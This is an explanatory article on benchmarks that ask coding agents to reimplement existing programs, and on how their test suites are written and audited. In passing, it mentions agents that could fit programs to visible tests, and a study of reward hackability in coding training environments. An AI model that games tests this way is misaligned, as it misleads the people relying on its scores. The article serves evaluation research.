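# Reimplementation benchmarks for coding agents and how their results are checked

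## What these benchmarks are and why checking is hard

A reimplementation benchmark tests whether an AI system can rebuild existing programs, usually without their source code. Graders then compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. The two main benchmarks of this kind are ProgramBench, which researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard published in May 2026, and MirrorCode, which the research institute Epoch AI published in June 2026 with METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems.

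One of the tasks in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is to reimplement gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The AI system gets the documentation, some example tests, and a copy of gotree that it can run on any input but cannot read. It has no internet access. It must write a new program that prints exactly what gotree prints when given the same commands. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI assistance would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions of gotree matched the original on 2,000 of 2,001 tests and differed on an edge case in a rarely used command for date annotations. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect, but it does not count as a solution under the benchmark's rule that every test must pass. Both judgements depend on what the 2,001 tests cover.

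A user runs a command-line program by typing its name, followed by options and file names. The program prints text, sometimes creates files, and returns an exit code, a number that indicates success or a type of failure. A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming job over many steps, writing files, running commands and reading the results. The model alone only produces text, so software called a scaffold supplies its tools, manages its memory and executes its commands. The MirrorCode scaffold, for example, provides a command shell, a file editor and a tool for running the code on the visible tests, and it condenses the record of earlier work when it gets too long for the model to take in at once.

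The reference program is the original, and the candidate program is the agent's submission. Execute-only access means that the agent may run the reference program but not read its code or binary file. A behavioural test runs a program on a fixed input and checks only what an outside observer could see, such as the printed text or the exit code. A test suite is a collection of tests, and held-out tests are tests the agent never sees while it works.

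The format appeals to benchmark builders because the reference program supplies the correct outputs. An ordinary test needs both an input and the correct output, and someone has to write both. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) describes how comparing two programs removes the need to write the output, since the tester can choose an input, run both programs and look for a difference. This only works if a reference implementation exists. An experiment in *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle* (2024) shows how much work this saves. Li, Wu and colleagues asked language models to write tests with expected outputs, then ran the reference software on the same inputs to check the predictions. Scores stayed below 40%, partly because many of the tests did not run. Those models were of the GPT-4 generation and newer ones would presumably do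 better, but a grader with a reference program does not need the predictions. For software design, where no program could supply the answer, Li and colleagues used a language model as judge.

Automatic checking saves more human effort on longer projects. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. A person would need a long time to review the result, but an automatic comparison of outputs works the same way as it would for an afternoon's work. Nobody has to solve the task by hand to get the answers, either. Open-source programs also provide a large supply of tasks. In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built 1,648 environments of this kind for training agents.

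### From skeletons to outside behaviour

Earlier benchmarks also used existing software as the answer key, but they relied heavily on tests of its internal parts, usually unit tests. A unit test calls a single function by name and checks the value it returns.

DevEval, first released as DevBench (Li and colleagues), contains 22 software projects in four groups of programming languages. The model receives a requirements document, diagrams of the classes and the calls between them, and a file layout, then writes the code file by file. The projects are small, with the Python ones averaging 276 lines, but GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the study, passed at best 8.9% of the acceptance tests (tests of the finished software as a whole) and 4.2% of the unit tests. These scores cover a subset of the projects and give larger projects more weight.

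Later in the same year, *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked agents to rebuild libraries, which are collections of functions for other programs to use. The researchers wanted tasks that experts would struggle with but that a machine could still verify. Their script empties the body of every public function in 54 Python libraries and deletes the private functions, leaving the files, the public function names and the arguments that each function takes. The agent fills in the missing code using a written specification and the library's own unit tests. It may run these tests as often as it likes, and they also determine its score. The best result on the 16 smaller libraries came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed 29.3% of tests after revising its code in response to test failures.

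*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) removes the skeleton files. The agent starts in an empty folder with a single document, averaging about 18,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), and must build one of 104 Python libraries without seeing any tests. In December 2025, the best agents passed about 40% of the tests. Less than a year later, *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) listed 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a comparison that gave its scaffold as Claude Code 2.1.140.

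But NL2Repo-Bench still uses the original project's tests, so the document has to give the names those tests rely on. If a library's unit test imports a function called `parse_date` and calls it on "3 May 2021", an agent that has written a flawless date reader called `read_date` fails at the import, before any dates are compared. Annotators therefore ran a scanner over the source code to list every class and function with its arguments, described each one in the document, and checked that none was missing. According to the paper, any omission or misaligned definition "would make the task unresolvable for the agent". The document also includes the expected directory structure. NL2Repo-Bench claims to provide no scaffolding or signatures, which is true of the folder but hardly of the document, since it describes much of the skeleton in prose.

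*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these benchmarks have the agent fill in predefined classes and method headers, so none of them tests how it would divide up a system by itself. This is perhaps a little harsh on NL2Repo-Bench, whose agents have to create and connect all the files. But any benchmark that reuses unit tests has to prescribe the functions those tests call, so the agent can't design that part of the system itself.

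DevBench already contained an alternative on a small scale. The acceptance tests for its command-line projects ran shell commands and checked the output. ProgramBench and MirrorCode grade only in this way. Such a test gives the same result however many files the candidate program has and whatever its functions are called. The candidate must still accept the same options and print the same messages as the original, but any user of the program can see those.

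The agent's job also differs from that in the best-known type of coding benchmark, of which SWE-bench is the standard example. There, the agent receives an existing codebase and a description of a fault to repair. In NL2Repo-Bench, it receives a description of what to build. Yang, Bao and colleagues point out that when the agent has a program to reproduce, it must find out some of the requirements for itself. The documentation lists commands and options, but the agent learns the details only by running the reference program and studying the results. ProgramBench's builders compare this to a developer asking a product manager questions. For instance, an agent that never tries an empty file may never learn what the program prints for one.

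### Why no test suite can prove a match

Two programs are equivalent if they give identical outputs for all possible inputs, a definition that *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) shares with most of the literature. Ideally a benchmark would establish whether the candidate program is equivalent to the reference program, but no general procedure can do this. This follows from a result in Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). Some properties, such as behaving like gotree, concern what a program does rather than how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

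Suppose a checker could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it behaved like gotree. For any program A and input i, we could write a program T that runs A on i, discards the output, and then does whatever gotree would do. If A stops on i, T behaves exactly like gotree, but if A runs forever, T never prints anything and so does not behave like gotree. We could therefore use the checker on T to determine whether A stops on i. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs and inputs, so the checker cannot exist.

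The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a proof about one particular pair of programs may still be possible, as it often is for real code. If both programs always stop and the inputs have a maximum length, one could in principle try every input. In practice there are too many, since there are more than 10^48 different files of just 20 bytes. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) classes exact equivalence as coNP-hard even when programs that never stop are set aside, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Showing that two programs differ is much easier, because one input that gives different outputs is enough.

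Benchmarks therefore test only a sample of inputs. The same work gives the probability that a sample misses a difference between two programs. If the programs differ on a randomly drawn input with probability δ, a single test misses the difference with probability 1 − δ, and m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − δ)^m. With 1,000 tests, the chance of missing a fault is about 1 in 23,000 if it affects 1% of inputs, 37% if it affects one input in 1,000, and 90% if it affects one in 10,000. *Functional Clustering* concludes from this formula that a few hundred random tests are sufficient, because most real defects affect a sizeable share of inputs.

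For a program such as gotree this is too optimistic. δ depends on how the tester draws the inputs. Random bytes would mostly produce error messages, and even a poor candidate could easily match the original on those. If the tester draws evenly from 40 commands, a fault that shows up in one use out of a hundred of a single command has a δ of 1 in 4,000, and 1,000 tests miss it more often than not. A user who works with that command all day would easily notice the same fault. Benchmark builders therefore choose inputs deliberately instead of at random. This can reach rare behaviour much sooner, but the formula then no longer applies, and the quality of the tests must be measured separately.

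Sampling can let a bad program pass. A good program can also fail, because a test may require something that was never part of the program's job. To illustrate both errors, suppose a small command-line tool called `tally` counts the words in a text file and prints them with the most frequent first. According to its manual, capital and small letters count as the same. The manual has no rule for ordering words that occur equally often.

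- **A faithful program rejected.** In one test file, "river" and "stone" both occur four times. The reference program prints "stone" first, because of the way in which its internal table happens to store words. The candidate program puts ties in alphabetical order and prints "river" first. It follows the manual in every respect, but the test compares the output character by character, and the candidate fails.
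- **A faulty program accepted.** Another candidate reproduces the order of ties perfectly, but converts only the letters A to Z to lower case. It counts "École" and "école" as two words, contrary to the manual. All the test files are in plain English, and it passes every test.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues acknowledge only one of these errors as a limitation of ProgramBench. They write that programs that pass may still diverge from the original on untested inputs, while those that fail are "definitively incorrect". They call the evaluation a "lower bound" on correctness, but if every program that fails is incorrect, the share that pass is an upper bound on the share that are equivalent to the original. They defend the tests as fair because the agent has the reference program and can discover any behaviour a test expects by running the same command. For `tally`, this is true only in a narrow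 sense. The agent can see how the reference program orders ties in any file it tries, but to predict the order in other files, it would have to reconstruct an internal table that has nothing to do with counting words. Proving that the alphabetical version is not equivalent to the original therefore doesn't settle whether it is incorrect, which depends on whether the task was to match the manual or to match every incidental behaviour of the original.

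A grader can't easily reduce both errors at once. If it ignored the order of lines, it would accept the alphabetical version of `tally`, but also a program that doesn't sort by frequency at all. More tests would help catch the program that mishandles "École", but they would also increase the chance of including an unfair one. Where a solution has to pass every test, one unfair test is enough to reject a faithful program.

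## Turning an existing program into a task

Reimplementation benchmark builders choose which programs to include and how much to tell the agent about them. These choices affect how often tests are unfair and whether a good score reflects skill at exploring a program, designing one or translating code.

### How ProgramBench builds its tasks

Yang and colleagues take their programs from GitHub, a website where developers publish source code in repositories. A repository qualifies if it yields a standalone executable, a file that a computer can run directly. The team looked mainly at projects in compiled languages such as C, C++, Go and Rust, because compiling these projects often produces an executable. A repository doesn't need tests of its own, and 59 of the 200 in the benchmark have none.

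A coding agent does most of the work of turning a program into a task. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold in which the model can only issue shell commands. It first compiles the program, looking for instructions in the project's files and installing missing components, and saves the commands that worked as a build script. It also writes the tests, with access to the source code, and removes the source code and anything else that describes the implementation, leaving only user documentation. Each of these three jobs had a $3 limit, so the agent's work on a task cost at most $9.

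Removing every trace of the source was difficult. In an early version, the agent compiled the program and cleaned up in the same container (an isolated environment with its own files). It was good at deleting the source code but often missed caches and build folders, especially in C and C++ projects, whose build systems vary a lot. Agents that later attempted the task found these files. The team now copies the executable into a fresh container where nothing has been built. They also replace the project's version history with a single anonymous entry, because the old history would reveal the project's name and web address.

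The fresh container holds the execute-only program, the usage documents and tools for writing Rust, Python, Go, C and C++. Some tests take images, audio or spreadsheets that a model may be unable to make itself, so a script copies these in, along with files in unusual formats. The script leaves out files in common text formats, so an agent rebuilding the PHP interpreter, for example, gets none of the PHP scripts from the tests and must write its own. Yang and colleagues would expect the same of a human developer.

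The median program has 8,635 lines of code in 50 files. The smallest has 212 lines and the largest 2.7 million. PHP, with 1.97 million lines, and the media converter FFmpeg, with 1.8 million, are near the top. Without dependencies, the outside libraries a program relies on, PHP has 278,000 lines, FFmpeg has 486,000, and the equally well-known database SQLite has about 75,000.

It isn't clear which count is closer to the agent's job. The median program has 10 runtime dependencies, and Yang and colleagues infer that a successful agent must often find and integrate third-party libraries. This is hard to reconcile with their setup, because the agent has no internet access and they install nothing specific to a task. In most cases, the agent presumably has to write the missing parts itself.

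The team also gives each task a difficulty score based on the number of code lines L and the number of dependencies D:

difficulty = log₁₀(L) + log₁₀(1 + D) − 2

They limit the result to between 0 and 10. A program with 8,000 lines and three dependencies scores 3.9 + 0.6 − 2 = 2.5, and ten times as many lines would add one point. The benchmark has 28 easy tasks (scores below 2), 143 medium tasks, and 29 hard tasks (scores of 4 or more). The formula is crude, and for 22 projects with unusual build systems, the team found no list of dependencies and entered zero, so those scores reflect size alone. Even so, average pass rates fell from easy to medium to hard for all nine models in the May 2026 experiments.

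### MirrorCode's programs and languages

MirrorCode has 25 target programs, three of which Epoch AI keeps private as a test set. For each task, Epoch AI assigns the agent one of six programming languages for the candidate program, so the 22 public programs give 132 tasks.

The programs include Unix utilities, data tools, interpreters, and software for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. Epoch AI sorts them into Small, Medium and Large. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives uuid and parseqsv as examples of small programs, which all tested models rebuilt reliably. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take a human engineer weeks to months. Yang and colleagues guess that an average ProgramBench task would take a human programmer days, weeks or months, but they did not formally study this.

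Line counts can also mislead about the size of a task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, lists pkl, a configuration language from Apple, at 61,000 lines and qsv_select at 87,000, although pkl is a whole programming language and qsv_select only selects and reorders the columns of a table. The 87,000 lines presumably cover the entire qsv toolkit, of which the task uses one command. The name of another target, giac_subset, also suggests that Epoch AI cut some programs down to a manageable part.

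Epoch AI's public leaderboard uses the 15 Medium and Large programs, including two of the private ones, and leaves out the Small programs. The agent must write each program in two languages, which makes 30 tasks. One language is mainstream, generally Go, and the other is usually Ada, which has much less public code.

Epoch AI also tried to avoid programs that would be unfair to rebuild. Yang and colleagues describe how the researchers vetted programs by hand for a preliminary version in April 2026 and chose four that a human engineer could feasibly reimplement under similar constraints. The documentation and behaviour had to be close to a specification, so that the task wouldn't become a puzzle about arbitrary details. The `tally` program would probably have failed this check because its order of ties is unexplained, unless the tests avoided ties.

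Epoch AI states that agents have enough information for the tests to be fair on all 25 programs. The June 2026 evaluation allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on the Large programs, and Clark reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one run that passed every test. This supports Epoch AI's claim for those 17, because a perfect run shows that an agent can pass the tests with the information it has, although that may include what the model remembers of the original program from training. For the other eight, the scores alone don't show whether the task is unfair or just hard.

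Yang and colleagues decided against such vetting. After several rounds of annotation, they concluded that distinguishing meaningful behaviour from accidents of the implementation was too subjective, and that doing it by hand would not scale to a large benchmark. They instead require a reimplementation to match everything the reference program does consistently and observably. This lets them include many more programs, but the benchmark may contain more tasks like `tally`.

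### When the agent can read the source

Like ProgramBench and MirrorCode, *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) grades programs by their outside behaviour. But it gives the agent the complete source code and asks for a translation into another language, as a company might want when it modernises an old system. It has 21 repositories in eight languages, with 11,616 tests. The repositories range from a 14-line web service, which the agent translates from Python to Java, to the calculator qalculate, which has 211,000 lines of C++ to translate into Go. The agent starts with an empty folder for the new version and the exact commands that the grader will use to build and run it, but it doesn't see the tests.

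When the source is available, the agent has to preserve the program's behavior but no longer has to discover it. Suppose the original `tally` correctly converts accented letters to lower case. An agent with execute-only access learns this only if it tries a word like "École", whereas an agent with the source can read the line that does the conversion. It can also read how the internal table orders ties.

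An agent may know what the old program does and still struggle to reproduce it, because the behaviour can depend on the old language. If the order of ties in `tally` comes from the old language's standard table, the new language's table may store words differently, and the agent has to imitate the original. Li and colleagues found this problem in real programs. Gitleaks searches code for passwords and other secrets by matching text patterns, but the pattern libraries of Go and Rust accept different syntax, so a pattern that works in one can fail in the other. The website generator hugo relies on Go's template system, which no Rust library fully reproduces. The best translation of hugo passed 46% of the tests.

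Even with the source code, agents failed most tests on large projects. Li and colleagues tested four combinations of scaffold and model, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025. On average, the agents passed 91.3% of tests for projects below 10,000 lines but only 15.3% for those above 50,000. Many agents stopped early. The time limit was four hours, but the average run time for each combination was between 16 and 39 minutes. The task manager taskwarrior has more than 52 commands, and the agents typically implemented 10 to 12, although they could have found all of them in the source. These failures had little to do with undiscovered behaviour, and newer models may well be more persistent.

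RepoMod-Bench also has an unusual check on fairness. It ran the tests on the original program and, where available, on existing versions in other languages. For example, jq, a program for processing data, has a Go version called gojq. If an independent version passes, the tests probably don't depend on incidental details of the original code.

### What each choice adds or removes

The three benchmarks give the agent different materials.

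| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode | RepoMod-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | No | No | Yes, complete |
| Executable | Yes, execute-only | Yes, execute-only | The agent can build it from the source |
| Documents | Usage documents | Program documentation | Any in the repository |
| Visible tests | None | About two thirds on average | None |
| Internet | No | No | Yes, for downloading packages |
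| Language | Agent chooses | Assigned, one of six | Assigned for each program |

Withholding the source code makes exploring the program part of the test. In ProgramBench's May 2026 experiments, the four models that Yang and colleagues examined closely spent between 22.6% and 34.1% of their turns running or inspecting the reference program, more than on anything except writing code.

Tests can reasonably require an exact match because the agent can run the original executable and see its output. With only a manual, it would have to guess the wording of error messages or the number of spaces between columns, and passing would depend mostly on luck. The documents save the agent from searching blindly for commands and options. The ProgramBench paper reports a review of all 200 repositories, which found no supported behaviour that was missing from both the documents and the program's own help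 text.

Visible tests shift the task from exploration towards sustained work on a known target. In MirrorCode, Epoch AI holds out an average of 34% of the tests, and the agent can use the rest to see what kinds of input matter and which features still fail. An agent in ProgramBench has to judge for itself when it is finished, and in the May 2026 experiments the agents judged badly. They submitted before reaching the limits of six hours and 1,000 steps in 98.1% of 1,800 runs, but no candidate passed every test. Many would probably have continued if they had been able to see the tests. However, an agent can fit its program to visible tests, which is why Epoch AI needs the held-out ones.

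Blocking the internet stops agents from looking up the original code, but it also stops them from installing libraries, which is how a developer would usually handle a task like reading a compressed file. MirrorCode allows no third-party libraries, so the agent has to write any such component that the assigned language doesn't provide. This tests detailed technical knowledge more than the ability to choose and combine existing parts. RepoMod-Bench tests more of that ability because it leaves the connection on for downloading packages.

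RepoMod-Bench has to prescribe the target language, since an agent could otherwise submit a copy of the source. ProgramBench leaves the choice to the agent as part of the design work. Agents chose Python in 36% of runs and the original's language in half. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues required a different language from the original's. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but the scores of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%. The researchers suggest that models may not know which language suits them or the task. If so, letting an agent choose can lower its score. MirrorCode avoids this problem by assigning the language. It can also test whether an agent that succeeds in Go can do the same in Ada, which gives more evidence of whether its skill depends on having seen a lot of similar code.

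### Programs that cannot become tasks

All three designs need programs that respond consistently to the same input, in ways an automatic test can observe. This excludes programs that depend on live servers. Yang and colleagues rejected chess-tui, which connects players to opponents on the website Lichess, and wiki-tui, which fetches Wikipedia articles. They also rejected aqua, which downloads software tools from GitHub. All three programs compiled, but they do little without a connection, and responses from a live website can change from day to day.

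ProgramBench includes 18 networking tools, such as web clients and port scanners. The container keeps a loopback connection, which lets programs on the same machine communicate, so the agent can start a small server and use it to study how the tool forms requests and prints replies. Covering the tool's behavior with a slow or faulty remote server would require simulating one.

ProgramBench runs every test on the reference program several times and discards those with inconsistent results. A program with random output can therefore remain in the benchmark while its random behaviour goes largely untested. One of the easy tasks is cmatrix, which fills the terminal with falling random characters. Its tests presumably concentrate on options and messages, since an exact comparison of the animation would fail even for the original program. If MirrorCode's uuid generates identifiers at random, as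 most programs of that name do, exact tests cannot cover that function either, but they could cover functions with fixed results, such as decoding an existing identifier.

Graphical programs are harder to include because a test can't read windows and buttons as simply as text. ProgramBench can handle programs that draw menus and panels out of text, such as the system monitor htop, because a test can operate a terminal and read the characters on the screen. Li and colleagues exclude graphical programs, along with libraries that can only be used from a particular programming language.

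*Building to the Test* (2026) gives an example of testing a graphical product. The product is a library of interface components, which show their behaviour only when an application displays them, so the 222 tests operate a demo application in a web browser. The agent may build any demo, but the demo must use the same identifiers as the tests, which is a milder form of the naming problem with unit tests. A working demo also doesn't show whether other developers could use the library in their own applications.

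The programs that remain cover a narrow range of software. In ProgramBench, 139 of the 200 are command-line utilities or developer tools. RepoMod-Bench accepts web services as well as command-line programs, but its two web services have only 14 and 762 lines. An agent could do well on all three benchmarks without building a large website with user accounts, a phone app or a service that thousands of people use at once.

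A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter also objects that most of the programs selected for MirrorCode are collections of standard functions with little architecture connecting them, so an agent can split the work into small pieces that language models handle well. This is plausible for gotree, whose 40 commands are probably fairly separate. It is less convincing for pkl, because the parts of a programming language have to work together, and Clark reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it successfully. But agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code and so must handle the structure of a whole language.

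## Writing the tests and measuring what they catch

The reference program supplies the correct outputs, but the test writer still has to choose the inputs and decide how much of each output a candidate program must match.

### Where the tests come from

One source of tests is the project's own test suite. Developers often add a test after they fix a bug, so their suites can contain inputs that an outsider would never try. But Yang and colleagues found that the existing suites consisted mostly or entirely of unit tests, which depend on the original's internal functions. Some projects, including SQLite and PHP, had tests that the benchmark could reuse.

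Testers can also run the reference program on real data, such as a published DNA sequence or a spreadsheet from a government website. Real files contain oddities that testers might not think to invent, such as a missing line break at the end or two date formats in one column. But most real files are well formed, so even a large collection may never trigger an error message or a rarely used option.

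An agent wrote 79.5% of ProgramBench's 248,853 tests by trying its own inputs on the reference program and turning the results into tests. It took the other 20.5% from existing suites. Each task has between 224 and 14,645 tests, with a median of 770.

When Yang and colleagues asked an agent for a thorough test suite in a single prompt, they got an average of 27.8 tests per task. Six specialised prompts, on topics such as help messages and configuration files, raised the average to 51.7. The method they adopted repeatedly showed the agent which parts of the program its tests had not reached, and it produced a median of 750 tests.

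### ProgramBench's loop

The agent that writes the tests studies the program, its source code, the documentation and any existing tests, then writes its own tests as short Python functions. Each function runs the program and makes one or more assertions, which are statements that must be true for the test to pass.

The agent then measures line coverage, the share of the reference program's source lines that the tests run. Suppose the tests for `tally`, the word-counting tool from earlier, never include an empty file. The measurement shows that the line printing "no words found" has not run, and the agent can see from the source code that an empty file would trigger it. The agent adds a test with an empty file, measures again, and repeats the process until coverage reaches a target.

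A line counts as covered as soon as it runs, whatever the test checks afterwards. An agent could therefore reach high coverage with tests that almost any program would pass. Suppose the file `words.txt` contains "River river stone". Here are two possible assertions about the same command:

```
result = run(["tally", "words.txt"])

# Weak
assert result.returncode == 0

# Strong
assert result.stdout == "river 2\nstone 1\n"
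```

The weak assertion checks only that the exit code is 0, which normally indicates success, so a program that prints nothing can pass. The strong assertion requires the exact text, with `\n` standing for a line break, so it fails if the program miscounts, sorts the words in the wrong order, or treats "River" and "river" as different words. An assertion that "river" appears in the output would be only slightly better than the weak one, because a program that printed the file back unchanged would pass.

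Yang and colleagues look for weak assertions with a linter, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns. Its 21 rules flag, among other things, tests that check only the exit code, tests that search the output for a string of fewer than 15 characters, and assertions that accept either of two results. One test of the kind it targets accepted output that began with a command for either of two compilers. Another ignored every error in its own checks, including failed assertions, so those checks could never make it fail.

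The agent has to revise the flagged tests and any that fail on the reference program. At the end, Yang and colleagues discard tests that the reference program does not pass consistently, as well as tests that a trivially incorrect dummy program passes. Yang, Bao and colleagues use much the same checks for the training environments in ProgramGym.

The share of tests that the dummy program passes is a rough measure of how weak the assertions are. The linter and feedback from running the tests on the reference and dummy programs cut this share from an average of 18.5% to 3.7%, and the final filter removed the remaining tests that the dummy passed. On the same tasks, the stricter tests lowered the pass rates of four leading models by 20 to 30 percentage points but did not change their ranking.

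Because the ranking did not change, Yang and colleagues conclude that the extra failures reflect real faults caught by stricter assertions, and not tests that just happened to become harder. But tests of obscure behaviour could also lower all four scores without changing their order. The size of the drop in scores is more informative because it exceeds the 15-point fall in the dummy's pass rate, so the changes must have affected more than the tests a trivial program could pass.

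The linter only prompts revisions, so tests that break its rules can stay in the suite. Two of the four example tests in the ProgramBench paper appear to break them. One loads a small table into the database DuckDB, selects the rows with a value above 150, and checks that the output contains "Bob" but not "Alice". "Bob" is much shorter than 15 characters, and a candidate could pass with a badly formatted table.

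The other example uses the candidate version of zstd to compress a file and check the result, then changes one byte and runs the check again. It looks only at exit codes, but it is a reasonable test of whether the program detects damage, since a program that always reports success or always reports failure would not pass. However, because the candidate creates the compressed file itself, it could pass with an invented file format that the real zstd could not open, so another test would have to catch that.

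Rejecting a dummy program is also a very low standard for a set of tests. The blog post *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* examines the tests for cmatrix, a program that fills the terminal with falling characters. Most of them check how the program handles its command-line options, and the animation tests only check that something happened. A dummy that does nothing would fail, but a program with a poor animation could score very highly.

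The post's author also had DeepSeek V4 Flash attempt cmatrix four times. The instructions suggested that the agent focus its own testing of such programs on help, version and error messages if it had trouble starting them. The model passed 81% of the tests on one attempt and 99% on the other three. These scores are consistent with the author's complaint, but they don't prove that the tests are weak, because the model may have remembered some of the original code.

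### Tests that the reference program fails

ProgramBench's published test files list some tests as ignored, with the reason `gold_fail`. "Gold" is the benchmark's term for the reference program, so the reference program failed these tests. A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, found many of them in every suite they looked at. One suite had 79, about 10% of its tests. The commenter thought this suggested that the tests might not correspond to correct behaviour.

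Yang and colleagues describe discarding tests that the original program can't pass, and the label fits that description. If these tests counted, no faithful program could get a perfect score. A version of the benchmark that bencalvert04 prepared for another evaluation framework also calculates the score from "active tests". The label therefore doesn't show that agents lose points on tests the original can't pass.

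The test-writing agent seems to have made a fair number of mistakes, although some tests may have failed because the program's output varies or because a test from the original project needed a different environment. Such mistakes are common. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write additional tests for 11 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed on the correct solution. One was written as if a function turned HTML codes into ordinary characters, when the function did the opposite.

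Rajan also had a language model judge the tests by reading them. In a sample of eight tests that the judge had approved, six failed on the correct solution. Running every test on the reference program can therefore catch bad tests that the judge misses, and a suite may have many `gold_fail` entries simply because its tests were checked carefully.

However, this check removes only one kind of mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that `tally` ignores numbers. A test that requires the exact output without numbers will fail on the reference program and be discarded. A test that only looks for "river" in the output will pass and be kept, but it doesn't check how a candidate treats numbers. Discarding the first test also leaves a gap unless another test covers the same behaviour. Even a few such gaps may matter, because a candidate agent could easily get wrong what the test writer misunderstood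 even with the source code.

### How much of the program the tests run

Yang and colleagues measured line coverage on a sample of 100 tasks, excluding third-party libraries and automatically generated code. ProgramBench's test suites covered an average of 79.7% of lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. The medians were 86.2% and 64.3%.

This is a good result for tests that can only run the finished program, since unit tests can directly call code that is hard to reach that way. But the comparison favours ProgramBench, because its agent aimed for high coverage while human developers may have had other priorities, and because its suites include tests from the projects themselves.

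Twelve of the projects have dedicated suites that test the program as a whole, and ProgramBench's suites had slightly lower coverage than these. Yang and colleagues report averages of 62.2% for their suites and 66.1% for the projects' own. The first number seems to be wrong, because their figures for the individual projects average 64.5%. They also write that their suites came within 10 percentage points of the projects' own on all but two projects, but the individual figures show larger shortfalls on four.

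Coverage varied widely between projects. For Atlas, a tool for managing database structures, ProgramBench's tests covered 54% of lines and the project's own tests covered 28%. For the typesetting program typst, ProgramBench's tests covered 66% and the project's own covered 85%. Reusing all of typst's tests would have given at least 85% coverage, so the agent must have missed many of them, been unable to run them through the executable, or had them removed by the filters. For doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, ProgramBench's tests covered only 13% of lines, so a candidate could leave out a large part of what doxygen does without failing a test.

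Low coverage is clear evidence of a gap, but high coverage is weaker evidence that tests would catch a fault. Suppose `tally` has an option to show only words that occur at least three times, implemented with the condition `count >= 3`. A test that uses this option on a file where "river" occurs five times and "stone" once will run the condition. If someone changes it to `count > 3`, the output stays the same, so even the strictest assertion can't detect the change. To detect it, the test needs a word that occurs exactly three times.

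Another problem with using coverage in reimplementation benchmarks is that it measures which lines run in the reference program, while the faults are in the candidate program, whose code may be quite different. For example, the reference program might search text with a single call to a third-party library. One test can cover that line, but an agent without the library may have to write hundreds of lines to replace it, and the coverage figure doesn't measure how many of those the tests check.

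### Counting the faults that tests catch

Mutation testing measures detection more directly. A tester makes many copies of a program, puts one deliberate fault in each, and runs the test suite on every copy. These copies are called mutants, and `tally` with `count > 3` would be one of them. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one valid test detects:

mutation score = detected mutants / all mutants

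A test is valid only if it passes on the correct program. Without this condition, a single test that always fails would give a perfect score.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026) used this method to measure how well coding agents write tests. It kept 165 of ProgramBench's 200 programs after removing tests that needed the internet, used too many resources or gave inconsistent results. For each program, an agent read the remaining tests and drafted a specification, a detailed description of the required behaviour. The final specifications have a median length of about 5,600 words.

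The researchers made 12,130 mutants from the drafts, about 74 per program. An algorithm paired each section of a draft with up to six reference tests that check it. For each pair, an agent altered the source code so that the program broke a rule in that section and failed the test. To isolate each fault as much as possible, the researchers had an agent rework the mutants, and they dropped the unsuitable ones. After this, 73% of the remaining mutants failed exactly one reference test, up from 32.4%. On average, a mutant failed only 0.17% of the other tests.

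Once the mutants were ready, the researchers had agents build programs and tests from the specifications. They used this work to find and correct specifications that were unclear or wrong. Manual checks then found that the specifications for 20 programs gave the exact line number in the source code at which an error should occur. Almost any edit to the code could change that number, so a test for it would have caught every mutant, whatever its fault. The researchers removed these line numbers.

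The agents being evaluated received only the specification and had to write a complete test suite. In a separate task, they had to write the program.

| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its program | Cost per test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
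| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The best suite missed nearly half of the mutants, although almost all its tests were valid. Some suites were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain, while Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer than the reference suites. More reasoning raised Sol's mutation score from 31.3% at its low setting to 46.5% at its highest, at about five times the cost.

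Other failures came from the choice of inputs. The code-search tool ast-grep can search several files in one command, and one mutant ignored all but the first. Opus's tests searched two files and caught the fault, but Sol's only searched one and missed it. Some failures came from weak assertions. Another ast-grep mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus's test triggered this fault but only checked that the script was long and mentioned the program's commands, so the mutant passed.

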